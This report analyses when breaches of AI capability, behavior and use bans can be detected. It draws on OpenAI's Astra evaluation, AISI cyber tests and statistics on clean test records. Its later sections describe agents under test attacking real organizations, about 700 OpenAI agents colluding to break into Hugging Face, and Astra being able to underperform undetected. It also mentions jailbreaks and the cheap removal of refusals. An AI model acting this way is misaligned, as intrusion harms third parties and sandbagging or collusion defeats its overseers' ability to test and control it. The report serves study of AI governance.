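# Detection before and after harm: how timing differs between AI capability, behavior and use bans

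## What are capability, behavior and use bans, and when can a breach of each be seen?

An AI prohibition, often called a "red line", is a rule that forbids something about artificial intelligence outright. Some prohibitions are already law, such as the ban on public social scoring in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Others are only proposals from scientists, companies and campaigners. Prohibitions also differ in what they forbid. A capability ban forbids any AI system from having a specified ability, whether or not anyone uses it. A behavior ban forbids an AI system from ever acting in a specified way, even if told to. A use ban forbids people, firms or states from using AI for a specified purpose.

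The choice between capability, behavior and use bans affects when a violation can be detected. In principle, a tester can find a forbidden capability before it causes harm. A forbidden behavior is often detected only when a system first performs it, and a forbidden use usually only after someone has carried it out. How far this order holds matters because some harms may leave no room afterwards for fines, repairs or better rules.

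### One danger in three wordings

A ban on AI cyberattacks can be written in any of the three forms. In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the gravest risks from AI, wrote one as a capability ban. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also known as the Beijing statement, states that no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. A model that sits on its developer's server and has never attacked anything would still breach this ban if it were able to carry out such an attack autonomously.

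A year later, members of a World Economic Forum council, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed red lines worded as bans on behavior. Their list in *AI red lines* includes "No breaking into computer systems", meaning that an AI system must not gain unauthorized access. Under their definition, a forbidden behavior stays forbidden even when it would serve a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) must not spy through webcams, even if the pictures would help the person it is working for.

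A use ban in the same field would prohibit using AI to disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. It would not ban the capability itself, so a power company could run the same software against its own network to look for weak points.

One can violate any one of these bans without violating the other two. A company violates only the capability ban if it trains a model that could rob a bank's computers unaided, then locks the model away. A much weaker office assistant violates the behavior ban if, when asked to fetch a missing file, it guesses a password and enters a server without permission, even though its user meant no harm and the system could never have caused a serious loss. A criminal violates the use ban if he has a chatbot write deceptive emails to a power station's staff, logs in himself with the passwords they give away, and cuts the supply, even though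 the chatbot never broke into anything.

Actual proposals mix these types of ban. The Beijing wording uses "be able to" for cyberattacks and self-copying but "take actions" for systems that seek power, which makes the power-seeking line a behavior ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for an international agreement, gives as one example a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The campaign lists this under behaviors, although releasing is something people do, as in a use ban, and "capable of" describes an ability, as in a capability ban.

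*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a 2025 post on the policy site OECD.AI, also words a behavior ban like a capability ban. Its example of a use ban allows a system to be capable of mass surveillance as long as nobody deploys it for that. Its matching behavior ban requires the system to be "unable", by design, to conduct public surveillance, but the explanation that follows shows that this means a dependable refusal. The agent must never track the neighbours, even on a user's instruction, and must resist "jailbreaking", the use of prompts that get round a system's safeguards. The difference matters to a tester because a system that refuses may still have the skill, and somebody may find a way to draw it out.

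### Where each breach falls between training and harm

A breach, the event that violates a ban, may come before any harm or be the harm itself. The table shows where a breach of each type of ban falls on the usual path from a model's training to harm.

| Stage | In the cyberattack example | Which ban it breaches | Earliest likely sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A developer trains a powerful model | None | A register of large training runs |
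| Ability | The model can carry out a serious attack unaided | Capability ban | A test of the model |
| First act | A system enters a computer without permission | Behavior ban | Live monitoring, or the victim's logs |
| Use | Someone turns a system against a power grid | Use ban | The AI provider's records, or the attack itself |
| Harm | The grid fails | No new breach | The blackout |
| Spread | Hospitals and factories lose power | No new breach | Reports from those affected |

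The path is a simplification, because the system's act and its use can come in either order. An attacker who orders a break-in begins the use a moment before the system acts. An agent that misbehaves during a test acts before anybody has used it for a forbidden purpose.

The ability stands near the top because training establishes a model's capabilities and every system built on the model inherits them, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They add that these capabilities are not visible from any single application. A regulator who examines a translation tool will not notice that the model underneath can also write attack software, so somebody has to test the model itself.

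Even then the test usually comes after the breach. Suppose a model gains the forbidden ability in March, a tester finds it in May, and no attack has taken place. People tend to call such a test a check in advance because it comes before any harm, but it comes two months after the breach. Those two months are the detection lag, the time from a breach to the moment when someone able to respond learns of it. A thief could have copied the model during that time.

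To detect a problem before a breach, a regulator has to monitor an earlier stage of development or ban something that happens after a model gains the ability. IDAIS proposed the first approach, with governments registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration wouldn't reveal a forbidden ability, but it would show where to test. The Global Call takes the second approach to cyberoffensive agents by banning their release, so a developer that tests before release can find the ability while still in compliance. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference held in London in December 2025, discussed a similar rule. It would ban the deployment of models that exhibit the capability to communicate through hidden messages. Strictly speaking, these two rules are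 conditions on release that are triggered by a capability. They seem better for early detection than a ban worded only in terms of what a system "should be able to" do.

Wording about results has the opposite effect. The Beijing line covers only attacks that lead to serious losses, so a tester who sees a model successfully attack a practice target must still argue that it would cause such losses outside the laboratory. The word "disrupt" in the use ban leaves unclear whether a failed attack counts. If it doesn't, the breach occurs only when the harm does, so nobody can detect it in time to prevent that harm.

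### Who has linked the kind of ban to its timing

Lawyers distinguish ex ante enforcement, meaning checks required before a system is built or released, from ex post enforcement, meaning penalties imposed after a violation. The World Economic Forum paper applies this distinction to use and behavior bans but has no separate class for capabilities. According to the paper, governance of use bans would typically be ex post, as with other limits on human conduct. For behavior bans, a mixture of design requirements and later penalties is expected, depending on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent. The paper also includes a warning that penalties alone may not be enough where the stakes are high. Its argument is based on how law ordinarily treats people and technology, and it gives no evidence on how soon anyone notices a violation.

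The OECD.AI post takes a firmer line on behaviors, arguing that developers should supply "proof in advance" that a system will not cross a red line, through engineering, testing and verification before deployment. It says China already requires providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content. But it also says that developers of today's large language models probably could not prove compliance with behavior bans. The post therefore supports requiring such proof, but gives no assurance that checks could identify a system that will cross a red line before it does so.

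Schwab and colleagues come closest to the ordering examined here. They read the AI rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models, including the European Union, and sorted the prohibitions by target. A capability prohibition covers what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses that capability. A use prohibition covers one application or setting, however capable the system is. An outcome prohibition forbids a harmful result, whatever the system's design or the intentions behind it. They then matched each target with a form of checking: evaluation beforehand for capabilities, enforcement against conduct for uses, and incident reporting and liability for outcomes.

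This scheme has no separate class for behaviors. The reason given is that legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons, so simply dividing prohibitions into behaviors and uses would have put almost all existing ones in the same class. A rule against AI break-ins could be classed under capability or outcome, depending on its wording.

The paper's summary concludes that "enforcement waits on harm" because prohibitions address what people do with a system far more often than what it can do. The team inferred this from the texts of laws, coding what the rules target but not measuring how long violations went unnoticed. The phrase also fails to distinguish use from harm, although a forbidden use can begin well before it hurts anyone. The sources differ on how to treat behavior bans. The Forum authors would split enforcement according to severity and feasibility, the OECD.AI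 writers want all the proof in advance, and the legal survey has no category for behaviors.

### An ordering with exceptions

Testing can reveal a breach of a capability ban before any harm occurs. A breach of a behavior ban usually comes to light when the act first occurs, and a breach of a use ban usually comes to light after the use has taken place. Evidence could overturn this ordering, and each part of it has at least one exception.

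The exception for capability bans is that testing can bring about the act it is meant to prevent. To learn whether an agent can attack computers, an evaluator has to let it try, and if the barriers around the test fail, the trial becomes a real attack. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two leading developers disclosed cases in which agents under test had acted without permission against real people and computer systems. The institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

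Behavior bans also have an exception, because testing can give warning before a breach. The Forum paper cites violations of its red lines that had already happened or that tests had shown to be feasible. An evaluator can build a dummy network, give an agent an ordinary task and watch whether it breaks in. A break-in would not strictly be a breach, since the network's owner agreed to the experiment, but the test shows how the system may behave against a real target.

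A use ban can also be breached long before any harm occurs. One of the Global Call's examples is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI systems, a principle the campaign says the United States and China have already accepted. A state would breach that ban on the day it handed over the authority, even if years passed without a launch. The breach might not be discovered early, though. Participants at the Athens Roundtable observed that it is hard to verify whether a human in a military chain of command really decides or merely approves what the machine proposes. A rival state also might not learn of the change soon enough to respond.

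### The Global Call in December 2026

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which manage the Global Call, launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 recipients of Nobel or Turing prizes. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. In its list of next steps, the campaign set a more modest goal for the same date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations on red lines or a joint ministerial statement opening talks on a treaty.

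As of early December 2026, governments have concluded no such agreement, and the autumn's main diplomatic texts do not appear to meet even the lower standard. On 7 September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for states to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Later that month Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

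France gathered some support for a milder text on 9 November. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. They also promised better alerts about serious incidents, and the developers among them promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reported. Six countries and ten companies signed at first, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. By late November the French president was claiming the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The text sets no shared risk limits, and CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. The Paris Call provides for the evaluations and incident alerts needed to detect breaches early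 or late, but it contains no prohibitions.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states "to begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), which would be almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

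One AI resolution goes before the full General Assembly this month. A UN committee approved the Russian-sponsored draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The draft excludes military AI. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) describes the text as mainly about giving developing countries access to the technology and preventing a few firms and states from controlling it.

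## Can a capability ban be checked before any harm?

The diplomatic texts of autumn 2026 do not ban any AI capability, but companies and government institutes already run the kind of test such a ban would need. In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks to see whether it has reached a capability threshold, which is a stated and testable level of ability. They can detect the ability before it causes any harm, but only once the model has it. They can also miss an ability the model has or wrongly conclude that it has one.

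### From a written threshold to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI may still build and sell a model that crosses one of the framework's thresholds if it has put sufficient safeguards in place, so the thresholds are not bans. But a regulator enforcing a capability ban would need to take much the same steps, and would differ mainly in what it did when a model crossed a threshold.

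The threshold has to be written before a model can be tested against it. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm of a new kind, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The condition about remedy matters for timing because detecting an irreparable harm after it happens would be of little use.

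For cyberattacks the framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find "zero-days" (flaws that the software's makers don't know about) in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

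"Hardened" describes a system that its owners have set up to resist attack. Words like "many" and "hardened" leave much open to dispute. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more principled way to choose the level. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm to find the point at which the risk exceeds that limit. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and her coauthors consider risk estimates for AI too unreliable to decide by, so they would use them to help choose a capability threshold and then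 rely mainly on capability tests.

Next, the testers need tasks that stand in for the threshold. Nobody can safely let a novice try to make a known biological weapon to see whether a model helps. OpenAI assumes that hands-on laboratory skill is one of a novice's main obstacles, so it gives its models four tests on troubleshooting laboratory work. For each test, it sets a score that would suggest the model has reached the threshold.

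The testers must then draw out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. Under OpenAI's framework, they use the strongest settings, the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the testers should also try training it further, as an attacker could.

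A model's test score means little without human scores to compare it with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, which the company released in September 2026, with specialists on the four laboratory tests.

| Test | Expert bar | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
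| Tacit laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only the top fifth of experts beat. In the tacit knowledge test, it is the score of the experts' most common answers. That test also shows why elicitation matters. Astra's raw score is well below the experts' score, but its corrected score is above it. Astra's two scores imply that it refused or sidestepped 16 of the 60 questions.

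Harder thresholds may have no such yardstick. To judge whether a model could help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI tests, among other things, how well it predicts the effects of mutations on a protein. The company set provisional bars for the new tests in this group partly by asking 14 outside experts, so those bars depend largely on professional opinion.

After the tests are scored, staff send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It may find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as an expert-led attack or a laboratory trial. The company's leadership makes the final decision. If a regulator enforcing a capability ban left this step to the developer, the company would decide whether its own product was legal.

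A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. A capability ban would be stricter, because the model could not lawfully continue to exist in that form.

### Computing power as an earlier signal

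All of these steps need a model to test, but a developer can estimate training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, before training begins. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure to class general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk, and it puts stricter duties on their providers. Ten thousand chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass that threshold in about 29 days. A regulator who knew the number of chips and the schedule could therefore tell in advance that a model would pass it.

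Training compute gives early warning, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. A developer could use the same amount of compute to train one model mostly to write attack software and another mostly to translate novels. The link between compute and ability also shifts over time. OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in how models reason can unlock new abilities with less training than before.

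Part of the same criticism applies to test scores. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors could confirm beyond doubt that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark, without learning whether the limit was in the right place. A ban on large training runs would be the easiest to check in advance but also the most likely to catch harmless models. A ban on an ability targets the danger more closely, but evidence of a violation arrives later.

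### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a test that measures something close to the ability covered by the Beijing statement's ban on autonomous cyberattacks. In older tests, known as capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. These tests measure single skills, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore made "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

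In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, from the American developer Anthropic, became the first model to complete the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

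A ban on being "able" to carry out such an attack would need to state how often a model must succeed. Even a success rate of three in ten could be enough for an attacker, who can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Ten attempts are also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for three successes in ten runs from about 7% to 65%, so the test could not have settled whether the model's true success rate was above or below a threshold of, say, 50%.

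The simulated network was also easier to attack than most companies' networks. It had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. In a real network, a failed attempt might alert the victim and spoil the next one, so the 83% figure overstates how well an attacker would do. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

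Under the Beijing wording, this result settles the "autonomously" condition in one setting, but not the question of serious losses. It was still a useful early warning, because it identified a specific skill under controlled conditions and gave owners of poorly protected networks reason to expect this kind of attack.

### Astra between August and September

OpenAI's treatment of Astra shows what such a warning can lead to. On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out the Critical cyber level. It published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that further tests were under way.

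OpenAI acted on the doubt without waiting for proof. It began moving Astra into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, and paused any Astra work that did not meet the new controls. It had previously required automatic monitoring only for certain training runs and tests, but from 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools.

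Larger delays followed, but the capability finding was not their only cause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI planned to deploy. The company's largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI linked the two-week pause to a July test in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra played no part in that break-in. The extra monitoring and the lockdown of Astra are therefore better evidence than the pause of what a capability test can change.

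OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses. Astra needed another 12 hours to break out of the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an account with no special rights.

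OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the designation on 1 September. Astra was the first model the company placed at Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026) and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers.

OpenAI took 26 days to go from first doubt to designation, and the model existed throughout. The company has given the date of its conclusion but not the stage of training at which Astra gained the ability, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out the detection lag. Under a ban on the ability itself, OpenAI would have been in breach before 6 August without knowing it. Regular tests of checkpoints, the copies a developer saves during training, would shorten the lag. OpenAI's framework allows for such tests where the company expects severe risk during development.

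Early detection led to precautions but did not stop the model. The model became harder for thieves to copy, staff watched it more closely, the public got a restricted version, and the makers of the browser and operating system learned of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first. It is hard to judge whether OpenAI followed its own 2025 rule to halt development, because the company didn't say in its August posts when it had specified the safeguards that would lift the halt.

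Critics of testing before release say it comes too late. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that a dangerous model can get out of the laboratory through theft or an accidental release, and cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model. CFG wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before development starts. Checks would then happen before there was a model to leak, but regulators would have to judge it from little more than its planned size, data and purpose.

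One company's restraint also doesn't keep a capability out of use for long if others can develop it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI tested GLM-5.2, a model with openly released weights, on a set of cyber tasks and found that it matched what a leading closed model had achieved four months earlier. Early detection at a leading developer may give defenders a few months to repair their systems. Enforcing a ban on every developer would require detecting each new model with the banned capability.

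### How a test can miss an ability

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a later user may find better prompts or tools. Limits on computing power during a test can also make a model look less capable than it is. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. A criminal or a state with a bigger budget could carry out stronger attacks with the same model.

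A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the capability in question. Mythos Preview at first couldn't complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's second simulation, which concerns industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading this as weakness in that field, since the model had got stuck on ordinary office computers. In later AISI tests, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who had certified in April that the model could not attack industrial systems would soon have had to withdraw the certificate.

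A model may also recognize that it is being tested and hold back. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to underperform, could do so without being detected.

A model can gain abilities after it is tested. CFG notes that scaffolding can add skills such as deception or hacking to a model that lacked them when tested alone. Further training can also add skills, but in the studies CFG cites, researchers used a little extra training to remove a model's refusals, in one case for perhaps 200 dollars. This exposed abilities the model already had, which a tester using a version that doesn't refuse would have found. Skills that come from new training data or new tools are harder to anticipate.

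OpenAI responds by testing again after important changes, such as releasing weights, letting customers train a model further or adding significant features. Smaller changes can go untested. If a model was below the High threshold, compressed or further-trained versions of it ordinarily need no new safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a large gain in capability, and someone has to suspect that gain without the test that would reveal it. CFG also expects agents that keep learning while they work, and a test done before release would no longer describe them accurately.

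Growth between tests causes the remaining misses. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With so few attempts, that difference alone could be chance, but the newer version's success on Cooling Tower also suggests growth, as does the wider trend. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and the next models substantially exceeded that pace. If tests are six months apart, capabilities would grow by a factor of 1.7 between them at the November rate and 2.4 at the February rate, so a twofold safety margin would be enough only at the November rate.

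### False alarms

An early test can also wrongly flag a model that lacks the ability. One cause is contamination, meaning that answers to the test were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that this score is inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in using a different published flaw that it recalled. To check, OpenAI tested Astra on flaws made public after its training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days. The newer test supported the original warning, but a regulator relying only on the public benchmark could not have known whether the score reflected real ability.

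Counting every refusal as a correct answer guards against missing an ability, but it can also credit the model with knowledge it lacks. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra withheld 16 answers and got 38 of the other 44 right. It needed to know only 10 of the withheld answers to reach the experts' 80%, which is plausible given its score on the rest. In a closer case, the same correction could lift a model to the experts' score when it lacks their knowledge.

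Artificial settings also inflate results, as with AISI's undefended network and the browser version without its usual defenses. The browser result was a false alarm until the experts noticed the missing defenses, and it counted as evidence only after the test was repeated against the official release.

Outside testing leaves some doubt about the Critical designation. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had Astra attack real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI's own experts had succeeded against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The designation may be right, but the published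 evidence doesn't prove it, because the threshold can be read either way on whether two such successes count as "many".

Developers often classify a model as highly capable as a precaution. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because it met the threshold in three of four laboratory tests, although two of those three may now be too easy to tell strong models apart, and laboratory trials could still change the classification. *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes OpenAI planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity. This caution is reasonable if a High classification only adds safeguards, but if it triggered a ban, models could be prohibited without confirmation that they had the banned capability.

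This problem is worse when the banned ability is rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 have the ability, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three are false. If a second, independent test of the same quality must also flag a model, about four in five of the remaining alarms are correct, but the two tests together catch only 81% of the dangerous models. A regulator can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, but reducing both requires better tests.

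Even well-founded alarms have drawbacks, and false ones have the same drawbacks without any benefit. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, for misuse and slow or stop it.

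Skeptics also argue, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch didn't bring the predicted disasters. The absence of disasters is weak evidence that the models can't cause them, since safeguards may have worked or capable attackers may not have tried. It is better evidence that a capability doesn't quickly or automatically lead to harm.

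### The case against banning an ability

The main objection to capability bans starts from that distinction. Critics argue that an ability harms nobody until it is used, and that most dangerous abilities have good uses, so the law should regulate what people do with a model. The objection is most convincing in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. A model that couldn't break in would not have found the flaws that Astra found in the tests on the browser and the operating system. OpenAI then had Astra write reports and fixes for those flaws, and passed the findings to the software's makers.

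Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, relays Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays for its tokens, then securing a system requires spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will. On that view, a ban would take the tool away from defenders who obey it and leave it to anyone who doesn't. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that as long as a developer runs a model on its own servers and can withdraw it, small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. If so, policing use would be early enough to prevent large-scale misuse.

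The reply is that an ability can lead to harm without anyone choosing a harmful use. OpenAI prepares for two dangers from a model like Astra: malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without authorization. A use ban addresses only the first. It also does little about theft, since a thief is unlikely to respect the terms of use and the developer can no longer withdraw the model. The argument from small-scale misuse also assumes that harm starts small, but OpenAI chose which abilities to track partly because the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

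How much an ability helps defenders also differs between fields. A software maker can repair a flaw once a model has found it. OpenAI expects few societal safeguards to be available against a new pathogen, so the ability to design one helps defenders less. The dual-use objection is therefore strong against a general ban on finding software flaws and considerably weaker against a ban on designing new pathogens. But the biology skills that testers measure, such as predicting how a protein will behave, are also useful in ordinary medicine, so a ban in that field would have to specify the most dangerous abilities and allow the rest.

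OpenAI kept Astra's advanced cyber ability but restricted access to it, with selected testers first and more defenders later. This meets much of the objection, but it relies on safeguards that hold when people try to get around them. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to extract forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account checks are meant to catch some of the remaining 8.5%. A ban on the ability itself is most useful where a single successful attempt could be catastrophic, because a regulator may not be willing to depend on these safeguards.

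## Can a behavior ban be checked before the behavior first occurs?

Testing cannot confirm that a system will always comply with a behavior ban, because the ban covers every task the system will ever carry out and a tester sees only some of them. By contrast, a tester looking for a banned ability can stop after one clear success, which proves the model has it. Tests can still catch a system that misbehaves often, and in 2026 they did so before release in at least two cases. But in the year's best-documented incidents, the people responsible learned of the conduct only after agents had acted against real computers.

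### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 tasks and it never breaks into a computer. If each task has the same chance p of a break-in, independently of the others, the chance of completing n tasks without a break-in is (1 − p)ⁿ.

The developer can't conclude that p is zero, since a very small p would usually give a clean record too. It can only rule out values of p so large that a clean record would have been surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if its probability is below 5%. The largest value of p that survives is therefore the solution of

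(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is roughly 3/n.

For 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.03%. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 300 break-ins a day.

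| Clean tests | 95% upper bound per task | Break-ins a day not ruled out, at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Lowering the bound to one break-in a year would take about 1.1 billion clean tests. A regulator who wanted 99% confidence would replace the 3 with 4.6, and the 10,000 tests would then rule out only rates above 460 break-ins a day.

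Tests can easily miss a real problem. By the same formula, a behavior that occurs once in 100,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests, but at a million tasks a day it would occur about ten times daily.

Rates this low do occur. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, about one in 23,500, a model had attacked a real organization. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had only about a 36% chance of including any of the six.

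### Where real use departs from the trials

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real tasks. The incidents of 2026 give reason to doubt both assumptions.

Four of Anthropic's six runs came from one test scenario, in which an invented company shared its name with a real website. The risk depended much more on the scenario than on chance differences between runs. If that is typical, running 100 scenarios 100 times each provides little more evidence than 100 independent trials, despite the total of 10,000 tests. The upper bound would then be about 3%, a hundred times higher than the developer thought.

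Agents can also influence one another, and a developer that tests them one at a time will not see that influence, however many tests it runs. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well they could attack software. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, some after noting in their reasoning that it was outside their task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one agent hesitating to run unauthorized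 code on Hugging Face's system, and another replying "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline.

Task difficulty also mattered. Of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A developer that tests only on solvable problems will rarely see what its agents do when they are stuck.

Members of the public may also look for failures on purpose, whereas test tasks are sampled at random. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the OECD.AI post that calls for proof in advance, points out that jailbreaks usually come from a directed search rather than random errors, and concludes that statistical error bounds are not enough. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets an agent to break a rule. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but once somebody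 finds that prompt and posts it online, anyone can use it repeatedly.

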